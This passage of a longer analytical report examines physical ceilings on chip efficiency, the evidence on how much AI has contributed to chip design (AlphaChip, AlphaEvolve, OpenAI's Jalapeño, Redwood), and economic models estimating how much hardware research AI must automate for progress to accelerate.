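Of the proposed changes, stacking transistors on top of each other is the closest to mass production. In June 2026 IBM presented a test chip that bonds two wafers together and fits about 100 billion transistors into the area of a fingernail. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* reports twice the density of the company's 2-nanometer chip from 2021, and either 70 percent more efficiency or 50 percent more performance. IBM expects the technology could reach the market in about five years (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). A 70 percent gain in efficiency equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Stacked transistors still turn their charge into heat, so they would bring chips closer to the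 CMOS ceiling without raising it.

Optical links send data as light, which avoids charging a long wire for every bit. They would ease the limits on communication, but Ho and colleagues did not include them in their ceiling. Data centers have long used optical fiber between racks, but bringing the light all the way to the processor is newer. Some delay would remain, since light travels only 16 centimeters during one clock cycle of an H100.

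Reversible computing could pass both the CMOS ceiling and Landauer's bound. A reversible chip keeps enough information to run each calculation backward, so it doesn't have to erase bits, and it recovers part of the charge instead of turning it all into heat. The slower it runs, the less heat it gives off. This suits AI because many chips can share its calculations (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If heat per operation falls in proportion to speed, twice as many chips at half the speed do the same work with half the energy, though this is worthwhile only where electricity is scarcer than chips.

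This technology is at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that a test chip from the start-up Vaire Computing used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Regular chips improve by that much in about a year. Vaire's co-founder told eeNews Europe that the company's first chip used a 22-nanometer process and deliberately simple logic. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as a proof of concept rather than a product.

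### What a ceiling does to acceleration

If a technology has a ceiling, its r must eventually fall to zero. The central estimate for CMOS leaves room for a 50-fold gain, or 5.7 doublings. At an r of 5, little more than one doubling of cumulative research effort would reach that limit, and further effort would bring no more gains.

In practice r would probably decline gradually. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the growth rate by the share of the ceiling that chips have not yet reached:

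growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β) · (1 − A/A_max)

With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, growth speeds up until chips reach 44 percent of the ceiling. Then r falls below 1 and growth slows toward zero, producing an S-curve whose steep part is the acceleration. In this version the slowdown starts only a little more than one doubling below the ceiling, but it could start much earlier if good ideas run out first.

Knowing that progress follows an S-curve doesn't show how close the top is. In a 2023 post, Brian argued that the methods behind AI were on S-curves and that progress was slowing or about to slow, but AI has improved enormously since.

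The table compares two scenarios for using up the remaining room for improvement. In the first, efficiency keeps doubling every two years, the long-run pace that Rahman found. In the second, AI does all the research and each doubling takes 0.57 times as long as the last, as in the earlier example with β = 0.2. In the final column, each doubling also takes at least one year, to allow for manufacturing.

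| Ceiling | Remaining gain | Doublings | Two years each | Each 0.57 times the last | The same, but at least a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 10 times | 3.4 | 6.8 years | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |
| CMOS, central estimate | 50 times | 5.7 | 11.4 years | 4.5 years | 6.8 years |
| CMOS, high estimate | 260 times | 8.0 | 16 years | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |
| Landauer's bound | 3 million times | 21.5 | 43 years | 4.7 years | 23 years |

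On the central estimate, chips get 50 times as efficient whether or not progress accelerates. This takes 4.5 years with acceleration and 11.4 years without it. These times are too short because they leave out the slowdown as chips approach physical limits.

The one-year minimum doubling time matters more when the ceiling is higher, because efficiency growth stops accelerating after two doublings and then stays at 100 percent a year.

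On the central estimate, chips could improve enough for a fixed power supply to run 50 times as many AI researchers of today's kind. Further growth would have to come from new kinds of chips, more electricity or better algorithms. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that algorithms could still improve about a trillionfold and that energy captured on Earth could power about 300,000 times as much AI hardware as in 2025. If those figures are roughly right, chip efficiency will reach its ceiling long before AI progress as a whole does.

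## What has AI contributed to chip design so far?

AI has made parts of chip design faster and some circuits about 10 percent smaller. Nearly all the public evidence comes from design, the work between deciding what a chip should do and sending the plans to a factory. Much of the past improvement in chips came from better manufacturing, where AI's contribution is harder to see.

AI can make chip design cheaper, speed it up, or produce better chips. Only the last directly improves what a chip can do. Cheaper design frees money for more research and makes specialized chips worthwhile for smaller markets. Faster design brings chips to buyers sooner. If every project took nine months less while price-performance kept growing by 49 percent a year, a dollar would buy 35 percent more performance at any given date. The gain would be one-time unless new chip generations also began to arrive more often.

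### From specification to working chip

| Stage | What engineers do | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decide what the chip's parts are and how they share the work | Compares options, though people usually choose |
| Logic design | Write code that describes the circuits | Writes and improves the code |
| Verification | Check in simulation that the code does what the specification requires | Writes tests, runs them and traces errors |
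| Physical layout | Place the circuits on the chip and wire them together | Places some large blocks, while older software does most of the rest |
| Tape-out | Make the final checks and send the design to the factory | Little, since standard tools make the final checks |
| Fabrication | Manufacture the chips | Helps to find defects and adjust machines |
| Testing | Check the finished chips and get software running on them | Writes and tunes the software |

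Logic design and verification can take 12 to 14 months of the roughly two years needed to design a complex chip, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Engineers check their work carefully because a mistake can delay a chip by months and cost more than $10 million for a second tape-out.

Conventional software automated much of chip design long before today's AI. Engineers write the logic, and design programs turn it into circuits, arrange them and calculate how fast they will run. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell most of these programs, now offer AI agents that operate them. The agents can propose changes to a circuit, but they all still rely on conventional programs to work out whether the changes help (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). OpenAI and Synopsys are also developing a model to run design tools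 by itself (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

The longest-running case is physical layout. A large chip design can contain hundreds of big blocks, called macros, and millions of small standard cells. Where the macros go largely determines how long the wires are, and longer wires use more energy and delay signals more. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper by Google researchers, presented a way to place macros with reinforcement learning. The researchers then published the method in *Nature* in 2021, and Google now calls it AlphaChip.

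AlphaChip divides the chip's surface into a grid, and a neural network places the macros on it one by one. A conventional algorithm then spreads out the standard cells in clusters, and a program scores the result. With the weights that outside testers chose on the advice of Google engineers, the score is

cost = wire length + ½ · density + ½ · congestion

Density measures how tightly the layout packs the circuits, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. Training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to a good score. The network learns slowly because it gets no score until the whole layout is finished. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) tries to fix this. Practicing on other chips first makes the network much faster. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on one open-source processor,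 a network without practice needed 48 hours to approach what a practiced one produced in six.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues, who developed the method, report AlphaChip layouts in three of Google's TPU AI chips (10 in the v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium) and in its Axion processor (7). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the wires in these TPU layouts were shorter on average than in layouts by Google's engineers. This would mean that AlphaChip both sped up the design process and made the chips slightly better.

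Outsiders have not been able to reproduce the advantage. A 2023 study at the University of California, San Diego, found that AlphaChip was often no better than older methods. Goldie and colleagues replied that the study had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used a twentieth as many programs to collect training experience as the original work, had stopped training too early, and had tested outdated 45- and 12-nanometer designs.

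The critics then repeated the work. In the latest version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, they started from the practiced network that Google released in 2024, used about ten times as many experience collectors as before, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7-nanometer designs. They also improved a rival method, simulated annealing. This method moves and swaps blocks at random, keeping the improvements and, at first, some of the changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The table shows their results for a four-core processor on a 45-nanometer process:

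| Method | Wire length | Power | Shortest clock cycle | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with practice | 100 percent | 4.57 watts | 1.53 nanoseconds | 21,507 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 87 percent | 4.51 watts | 1.53 nanoseconds | 896 processor-hours |
| RePlAce, an older academic program | 81 percent | 4.49 watts | 1.49 nanoseconds | 0.3 processor-hours |
| Cadence's commercial program | 70 percent | 4.43 watts | 1.44 nanoseconds | 2.6 processor-hours |
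| Human experts | 78 percent | 4.47 watts | 1.40 nanoseconds | under 12 hours of work |

(The clock cycle here is the 1.3 nanoseconds that the designers aimed for plus the delay of the slowest signal.)

This was one of AlphaChip's worse results. Across nine tests, AlphaChip met timing targets better than annealing in six, but annealing produced shorter wires in seven. On the only 7-nanometer design Google has made public, annealing did better on both wire length and cost. In the test shown above, the human layout had a much worse cost than AlphaChip's (1.26 against 0.97) but ran faster and used less power. The network had learned to lower this cost, which was a poor guide to the finished chip's performance.

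Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Igor Markov, who attacked the *Nature* paper in a widely read article, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had co-written one of the studies he relied on. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company that uses AI to design chips. *Nature* investigated the paper and kept it, adding a clarification in 2024. But as of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code needed to check the paper's results, according to Cheng and colleagues.

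The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A network trained on Google's unpublished designs may work well for Google, whose chip engineers have good reason to reject bad layouts, while the public version performs worse than good older methods. In a blind test inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. License terms forbid Google from publishing the details, and the commercial programs have improved since.

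For acceleration, the size of the possible gain matters more than which method wins. The fastest layout in the table allows a clock about 10 percent faster than AlphaChip's, and the most efficient one uses 3 percent less power. Layout software could already place these blocks in about 20 minutes, so a better AI method mostly replaces another program and saves only a little human work.

### Smaller circuits and faster software

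AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. This method suits logic design because engineers describe circuits in code. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing TPUs, and that one of its circuits went into the next generation. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the circuit counterintuitive yet efficient. The circuit improved the chip, though his comment doesn't show by how much.

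*EvolVE* (2026) reports an academic test that gives a rough idea of how large such gains are. Its system also uses language models to improve circuit code in repeated rounds. It made a circuit for multiplying matrices 12 percent faster in the same area, and shrank a circuit for image processing by 6 percent at the same speed. On another circuit, it came within 1 percent of the human design, which suggests the engineers had left little to improve.

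AlphaEvolve has also sped up software on existing chips. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied it to a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. On the TPU v5e, one operation became 1.31 times as fast and another 1.18 times. For the first speedup, AlphaEvolve split a table of numbers in two, which happened to let Google's software make better use of the chip's fastest memory. An engineer would have had trouble finding this change by hand.

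A 31 percent gain from software is larger than most of the circuit gains and requires no factory, but it doesn't improve the chip itself. In the growth model, faster software counts as algorithmic efficiency, which has its own returns to research, so also including it in chip progress would count it twice.

### Jalapeño: how long a design takes and what AI adds

OpenAI developed Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models, with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work. A complex chip usually takes 18 to 24 months.

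The comparison depends on the starting date. At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first logic code and dated the architecture to late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team, and get about 16 months to the tape-out in November 2025. Peddie gives the same figure in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*. Sixteen months is fast for a team's first chip, but only slightly below the usual range.

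OpenAI credits the fast schedule partly to AI, but also to Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon and to the joint development of hardware and software. Shan and colleagues, who saw the chip in OpenAI's lab, take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up design, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic choices and a strong team. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, said engineers launch hundreds of AI agents to check the logic, fix slow signals and shrink circuits. No one has published a comparison with a similar team that worked without such agents.

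OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10 percent, and the area of another set of arithmetic circuits by 8 percent. The gain on a single 16-bit multiplier was 56 percent, but the multiplier is only one part of a larger unit, so the percentage gain is smaller for that unit and smaller still for the whole chip. If the matrix engine and the other arithmetic circuits together fill half of the chip, the savings free up 4 to 5 percent of its area. Even a 10 percent saving across the entire chip would equal only about three months of price-performance growth at the recent rate.

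Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said human designers would have needed weeks to find these optimizations, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. So part of the chip's apparent improvement comes from faster design, because people could have found the same savings, but not before the deadline.

Jalapeño's overall gain is much larger than 10 percent. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three language models. Most of this gain can't come from AI-designed circuits. Jalapeño uses a 3-nanometer process, while Blackwell uses one from the 5-nanometer family. By TSMC's figures, that difference alone cuts power use by about 30 percent, which raises work per watt by a factor of about 1.4. Jalapeño also has newer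 memory and an architecture that moves data less.

Shan and colleagues therefore consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of manufacturing process and memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño still produced more text per megawatt than Rubin, and about as much per dollar. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests. Jalapeño's lead in text per megawatt suggests that its architecture is good, and the public accounts of AI's role credit that architecture to people.

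AI also wrote much of the software for Jalapeño. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts, and the team got three models running well within two months. A new chip often performs badly until programmers learn to use it. Making the chip useful sooner is one of the clearer benefits of AI in the last stage, testing.

### Redwood and the companies that want to automate everything

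In August 2026, a start-up called Architect Labs announced the most complete automation of chip design so far. Two people wrote the specification for Redwood, a chip meant to run AI models in robots and drones. The company says its AI system then wrote all of the logic, the tests and the basic software in under two weeks. If someone changes the specification, the system can usually produce and check a new version in less than 48 hours.

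Redwood runs language models, but on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Engineers commonly use FPGAs to test logic before they pay to make a custom chip. The FPGA version runs at 250 million cycles per second, a fraction of the speed of a finished AI chip. It shows that the logic works, and the company reports finding no bugs when it first moved the design from simulation to the FPGA. The tests covered over 95 percent of the code and of the intended functions, but the untested remainder could still contain a rare bug.

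The evidence that Redwood is a better chip is weaker. Architect Labs says it would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. That compares a measurement of the Jetson with a projection for Redwood from the FPGA to an 8-nanometer process, which no layout or manufacturing run has tested yet. A chip designed for a narrow task should also beat a general-purpose one at that task, whoever designs it. So far, Redwood is evidence of a much faster and cheaper design process.

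People still make most of the decisions about a chip's architecture, but AI agents devised a new type of general-purpose processor, Frostbite, according to Downing (2026) in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor that handles its instructions strictly in order, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for it. If a manufactured chip comes close to these results, AI will have contributed far more than a 10 percent saving in area, at least for some kinds of program.

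Other companies have shown less. Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $300 million in January 2026 at a $4 billion valuation. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, it wants to make design so fast that chips and AI models can evolve together, and to let companies have their own chips without employing hundreds of designers. So far it has released a language model, described in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. The model cost $32 million to develop and is good at programming, and a private version runs the company's design system. The model is a useful tool for designing chips, but it doesn't show that the company has designed a better chip.

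Cognichip sells AI models that it trained on more than ten million examples of chip design. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, its chief product officer says the models can turn a specification into logic, check and improve that logic, and cut months of work to days. These are the company's own claims, and a buyer would want to see them confirmed on a difficult chip.

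### Process, materials and lithography

AI did not change the manufacturing process in any of these cases. Jalapeño's designers used a TSMC process also available to their competitors. But better transistors accounted for at least half of the doublings in AI chip performance between 2018 and 2024, so AI that only designs circuits would leave out a large part of hardware research.

AI also has uses in manufacturing. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light, which blurs very small patterns. Engineers correct for this by calculating a distorted pattern that will print correctly, and machine learning can speed up the calculation. Factories also use it to spot defects in images of wafers and to keep machines adjusted. In materials research, models can predict which compounds are worth making. These methods save time and raise the share of chips that work, which makes each chip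 cheaper. It is much less clear that they have made a new node arrive sooner or improved its transistors, and chipmakers keep the details of process development secret.

TSMC promises that its newest AI product, the AI Design Kit, will help its customers design chips faster as nodes become more complex, according to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*. The kit could help designers get more out of a new process, but it doesn't develop new processes.

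AI has made more progress in chip design than in manufacturing because design offers faster feedback. An agent can use a simulator to check within minutes or hours whether its logic works, so it can try thousands of versions. Feedback gets slower closer to the physical chip. According to Huxiu, a circuit that looks better at an early stage often turns out no better after layout, and finding out can take days. A new manufacturing process requires experiments on real wafers, which take even longer.

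### How much of hardware research does AI do?

The automation share of hardware research, f_H, is the fraction of its tasks that AI performs. Nobody has measured it. The closest data come from ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI agents for chip design. According to Huxiu, the company says verification takes about 60 percent of engineering time and logic design about 25 percent. If that is right, the two stages where AI is most useful take up about 85 percent of engineering time. ChipAgents benefits from a high figure because it sells automation for these tasks.

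Few companies work the way Architect Labs does. ChipAgents says that more than 120 chip companies use its product, but according to Huxiu, a typical trial of such tools involves fewer than ten engineers and lasts a year or more. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys planned to make its seven design agents generally available only by the end of 2026. It seems reasonable to guess that AI does 10 to 30 percent of logic design and verification across the industry, and no more than 10 percent of everything else, including process research.

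The result also depends on how much of hardware research is design, which is unknown too. The table tries three values:

| What AI does | Design is a third of hardware research | Design is half | Design is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of logic design and verification, nothing else | 3 percent | 4 percent | 6 percent |
| 30 percent of logic design and verification, 10 percent of the rest | 16 percent | 19 percent | 21 percent |
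| All logic design and verification, 10 percent of the rest | 36 percent | 48 percent | 61 percent |

The first two rows put today's f_H between 3 and 21 percent. The last row is the case where every chip company completely automates these two stages and AI makes no further progress elsewhere. People would still do more than a third of hardware research, or nearly two thirds if design is the smaller part.

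Even what counts as a task is uncertain. When OpenAI's engineers launch hundreds of agents to shrink a circuit, the agents mostly do work that nobody would have paid people to do. Counting all of it would make f_H look very high, although the engineers may have handed over only a small part of their jobs. The estimates above count only work that people would otherwise have done, and an industry survey of engineers' hours could easily change them by a factor of two.

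## How much of chip research would AI have to do for progress to accelerate?

If chip research has an r of 5, progress would accelerate once AI did about 20 percent of that research, even if AI did no other work. At an r of 2 the share is 50 percent, and below 1 no share is enough. These figures come from a 2026 economic model in which AI takes over part of each field. A simpler analysis from 2025 covers the case in which AI takes over whole fields.

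### Forethought's three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note for the research group Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train models and to use finished ones. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the thinking that researchers now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, so that the same factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and do everything this requires, including mining the raw materials.

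The loops have different delays. Training a leading model takes about three months. Factories can often start making a new chip design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that it would take about a year to make as many new chips as already exist. New factories take years to build. AI will probably take over software research first, because AI companies can collect training data from their own staff and the work needs no physical experiments. Chip researchers work at other companies, do more varied tasks and often pass on their skills through apprenticeship, which leaves little for an AI system to learn from.

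Forethought uses the same test for acceleration, an r above 1. The table gives its estimates, which it calls very rough:

| Loop | Estimated returns | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50 percent | – |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65 percent | 75 percent |
| Chip production | 1 or slightly more | 80 percent | 90 percent |

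The figure for chip production is based on the reasoning that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns are 1 even if robots never improve. Any improvement raises returns above 1. Mineral scarcity could lower them, although innovation has so far more than made up for it. All the probabilities assume that nothing like regulation or war interferes.

### From an r of 5 to an r of 4

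Forethought's estimate for chip technology starts with the r of about 5 from the history of Moore's law and adjusts it three times. The starting value is probably a little high, because it was measured for transistor counts, and Forethought applies it to computing speed per dollar, for which r is about 4.

The first adjustment lowers r from 5 to 3, because AI can supply the thinking in chip research but not the test wafers and laboratory equipment. This assumes that 1 percent more thinking adds 0.6 percent to research effort. Lowering r is clearly right, but the figure of 0.6 is a guess.

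Forethought then raises r from 3 to 6.8, because better chips can also be used to train more capable AI. This adjustment has the largest effect and the weakest support. It implies that each doubling of price-performance multiplies research effort by almost 5, whereas extra copies alone would double it. Ten times the compute would multiply research effort by nearly 190. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, that compute could run about three times as many copies of a suitably larger model, so each copy would have to do about 60 times as much research as a copy of the old model.

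A factor of 60 seems high for chip research as a whole, though the field surely includes some very long tasks. In the earlier example, where ten times the compute cuts errors from 1 percent of steps to 0.66 percent, the success rate rises 60-fold only on tasks of about 1,200 steps, which the old model would almost never complete. Still, the adjustment can't reasonably lower r, since a developer can always use the new chips to run more copies of the old model.

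*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives another reason for caution, using a model of software research in which people still have to do some of the tasks. More efficient AI adds labour to the tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that needs people. In the long run, the smaller of these two effects determines how fast research capacity grows. This doesn't directly undermine Forethought's estimate, which assumes that AI already does all the thinking, but it suggests that the 6.8 would be misleading for the period before that.

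Forethought's last adjustment lowers r from 6.8 to 4, because chip gains will be harder to find as physical limits approach. This single discount of about 40 percent can be right only on average, since it is too large for the next few years and too small when chips are close to those limits. In the simple S-curve with a ceiling at 50 times today's efficiency, an r that was 5 far below the ceiling is still about 4.5 today. It falls to 3, a 40 percent discount, once chips are six times as efficient as now, and to 1 once they are 22 times as efficient.

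Together, the three adjustments lower r by only a fifth, because the increase for capability offsets most of the two reductions. The next table applies the same proportional changes to other starting values.

| Starting r | Thinking only | With more capable AI | With harder future gains | All adjustments except capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (transistors) | 3 | 6.8 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 4 (price-performance) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
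| 2 (processor speed) | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Only one combination falls below 1, and it starts from processor speed, which understates how much chips have improved for AI. But without the capability adjustment, the price-performance figure is only 0.4 above the threshold, and manufacturing experience or better laboratory computers could account for that difference.

A central estimate of 4 for r is hard to reconcile with a probability of only 65 percent that r exceeds 1. If uncertainty about r followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on 4, a 35 percent chance of falling below 1 would make one standard deviation a factor of about 37. The disagreements over the chip data are much smaller, so the 65 percent presumably also reflects doubts about whether the method works at all.

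Forethought's combined estimate of 75 percent makes sense only if the software and chip technology loops might both fail for the same reason. If they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one accelerates would be about 83 percent. The total should be even higher, because the two together could accelerate when neither could alone.

### When two fields help each other

Tom Davidson, one of the note's authors, later worked with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek on a more general model. Davidson and colleagues let AI do only part of the research and let progress in one field speed up research in another. The simplest case has two fields, software and hardware. Call their levels of technology S and H:

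growth rate of S ∝ H^a · S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H ∝ S^b · H^(−β_H)

The exponents a and b are the spillovers. If a is 0.5, for example, doubling the quality of hardware makes software improve about 1.4 times as fast. β_S and β_H are the two difficulty exponents. Without spillovers, both fields would slow down. With them, growth explodes if

β_S · β_H < a · b

To see why, suppose that hardware improves by m percent for every 1 percent that software improves. Software then speeds up if a · m is greater than β_S, and hardware speeds up if b is greater than β_H · m. For both to speed up, m must be between β_S/a and b/β_H, which is possible only if β_S/a is less than b/β_H, the condition above.

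Progress can therefore accelerate even if neither field could accelerate by itself. With a β_S of 1 and a β_H of 0.2, the product of the two spillovers has to exceed 0.2, so 0.45 each would be enough. Spillover in only one direction wouldn't work. If better chips sped up software research but better software did nothing for chip research, b would be zero, so the product would be too, and both fields would eventually slow down.

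AI creates spillovers in both directions. The number of AI workers that a fixed budget can run is proportional to S · H, since it doubles when either the software or the chips become twice as efficient. Let f_S and f_H be AI's shares of the tasks in software and hardware research. The model assumes that 1 percent more AI workers adds f_S percent to effort in software research and f_H percent in hardware research. With λ at 1, the spillovers are a = f_S and b = f_H. Each field also helps itself, which reduces its own difficulty by the same amount, so the condition becomes

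(β_S − f_S) · (β_H − f_H) < f_S · f_H

Multiplying out, canceling and dividing by β_S · β_H turns this into something much simpler. Since r is 1/β when λ is 1, progress accelerates if

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

(If one of the brackets is negative, that field accelerates without help from the other, and the simple version still holds.)

### The condition for the whole economy

The full model drops the fixed budget. AI workers also produce goods and services, companies spend part of the proceeds on more chips, and those chips run more AI workers. Davidson and colleagues find that growth then becomes explosive if

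f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1−α) > 1

Here f_Y is AI's share of the tasks in producing goods and services, f_A is its share of research on all other technology, and r_A is the returns to that research. Each term is the further increase in AI workers that results from a 1 percent increase in AI workers.

One percent more AI workers adds f_H percent to hardware research effort. Over time this raises price-performance by f_H · r_H percent, so the same spending runs f_H · r_H percent more AI workers. The software term works the same way, but through algorithmic efficiency. The f_Y term reflects economic output. One percent more AI workers raises output by f_Y percent, and if the economy keeps spending the same fraction of its output on computing, it can pay for f_Y percent more AI workers.

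The last term also works through money, but reinvestment amplifies the effect. Better technology in the rest of the economy raises output, some of the extra output pays for more machines and buildings, and these raise output again. If α, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, is 0.4, this process multiplies the original gain by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With an r_A of about 0.3, the value for the US economy as a whole, the last term is about 0.5 · f_A.

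When the four terms add up to more than 1, every 1 percent increase in AI workers eventually leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent. Davidson and colleagues use an r_H of 5 and an r_S of about 1, which gives these thresholds:

| Where AI does part of the work | Condition | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f > 1 | 20 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 6f > 1 | 17 percent |
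| Research of all kinds and production | about 7.5f > 1 | 13 percent |
| Software research only | f > 1 | about 100 percent |

Hardware research affects the result most because its r is so high. Automating one more percent of it has the same effect as automating five more percent of production. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a general audience by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts this ratio at about ten, but that doesn't follow from the condition. Ten is roughly the ratio for hardware research compared with research on all other technology.

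AI may already do between 3 and 21 percent of hardware research, though that is a guess. For software, Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that AI did 26 percent of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If AI did 26 percent of all software research, it would have to do 15 percent of hardware research to cross the threshold. But one leading company isn't typical of the field, and having AI do work under light supervision isn't the same as fully automating it.

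The thresholds are also this low because the model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more work on AI's tasks can always compensate for a lack of work on human tasks. With an f_H of 20 percent, a 32-fold increase in AI labour doubles total research effort even if human researchers do no more work, and another 32-fold increase doubles it again. Real projects may stop benefiting from extra AI labour much sooner, and Davidson and colleagues study such bottlenecks in a separate version of the model.

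### How the threshold changes with r

In *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"*, which covers an earlier draft of the model, Luk (2025) pointed out that the low threshold comes mainly from the large r for hardware research (r_H), which is hard to measure and may not stay constant. He calculated that if r_H is 2 instead of 5, the required share under uniform automation rises from 13 to about 22 percent.

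The same calculation works for other values. If AI does only hardware research, the required share is 1/r_H. In the other columns, r_S is 1.

| r_H | Hardware research only | Software and hardware research | Research of all kinds and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 percent | 13 percent | 11 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent | 17 percent | 13 percent |
| 4 | 25 percent | 20 percent | 15 percent |
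| 3 | 33 percent | 25 percent | 18 percent |
| 2 | 50 percent | 33 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 | 100 percent | 50 percent | 29 percent |
| 0.5 | impossible | 67 percent | 33 percent |

The row for an r_H of 3 matters more than the row for 5, because the relevant figure is closer to Forethought's 3 if AI takes over only thinking. AI would then have to do a third of the thinking in hardware research, rather than a fifth, for progress to accelerate. Fully automating logic design and verification at every chip company would probably still be enough, since AI would then do an estimated 36 to 61 percent of hardware research. If r_H were 2, AI would have to do half, and automating those two tasks might not be enough.

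The right-hand column changes much less than the left. Even if chips stopped improving (an r_H of zero), automating 40 percent of everything else would be enough, because AI workers could still earn the money to pay for more AI workers. Uncertainty about r_H therefore matters more for whether chip research alone could drive acceleration than for an economy in which AI works everywhere.

Luk also asked how to reconcile the low thresholds with the views of more cautious economists. He cited Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by 0.7 percent in total over ten years, and William Nordhaus's 2021 conclusion that a singularity was not near, perhaps on the order of a century away. Some of this disagreement is about speed rather than direction, since an economy can pass the threshold long before growth looks unusual. But Luk also objected to the model itself. If people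 keep wanting some services, such as care and company, from other people, they may spend a growing share of their income on them. AI would then account for a shrinking share of the value of production as it got cheaper.

### What the estimates take for granted

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they based their estimates of returns on human researchers. Many copies of one AI model may think too much alike, so doubling their number could add less than doubling the number of people. If λ is only 0.5 for AI labour and β stays at 0.2, r is 2.5 and the required share for hardware research alone doubles to 40 percent. More capable AI could just as well raise r.

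Their figure for software comes from chess engines and computer vision, because historical data on research into large language models are scarce. Forethought gives a range for r_S of 0.4 to 3.6. At 3.6, automating 28 percent of software research would be enough by itself, while at 0.4 even full automation would not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls the evidence on software returns inconclusive, but treats explosive growth from software as plausible enough to prepare for. The uncertainty matters much less for the two fields together, because with r_H at 5, the joint threshold lies between 12 and 19 percent across the entire range of r_S.

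The model also assumes that the economy divides its resources in fixed shares, including the share of output that goes into computing. But that share has risen quickly. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, far faster than the economy grows. Companies would probably also move compute toward the research with the highest returns. Such shifts can speed up progress for years, but they must eventually end because no share can exceed 100 percent. They therefore affect the timing of acceleration more than the long-run threshold.

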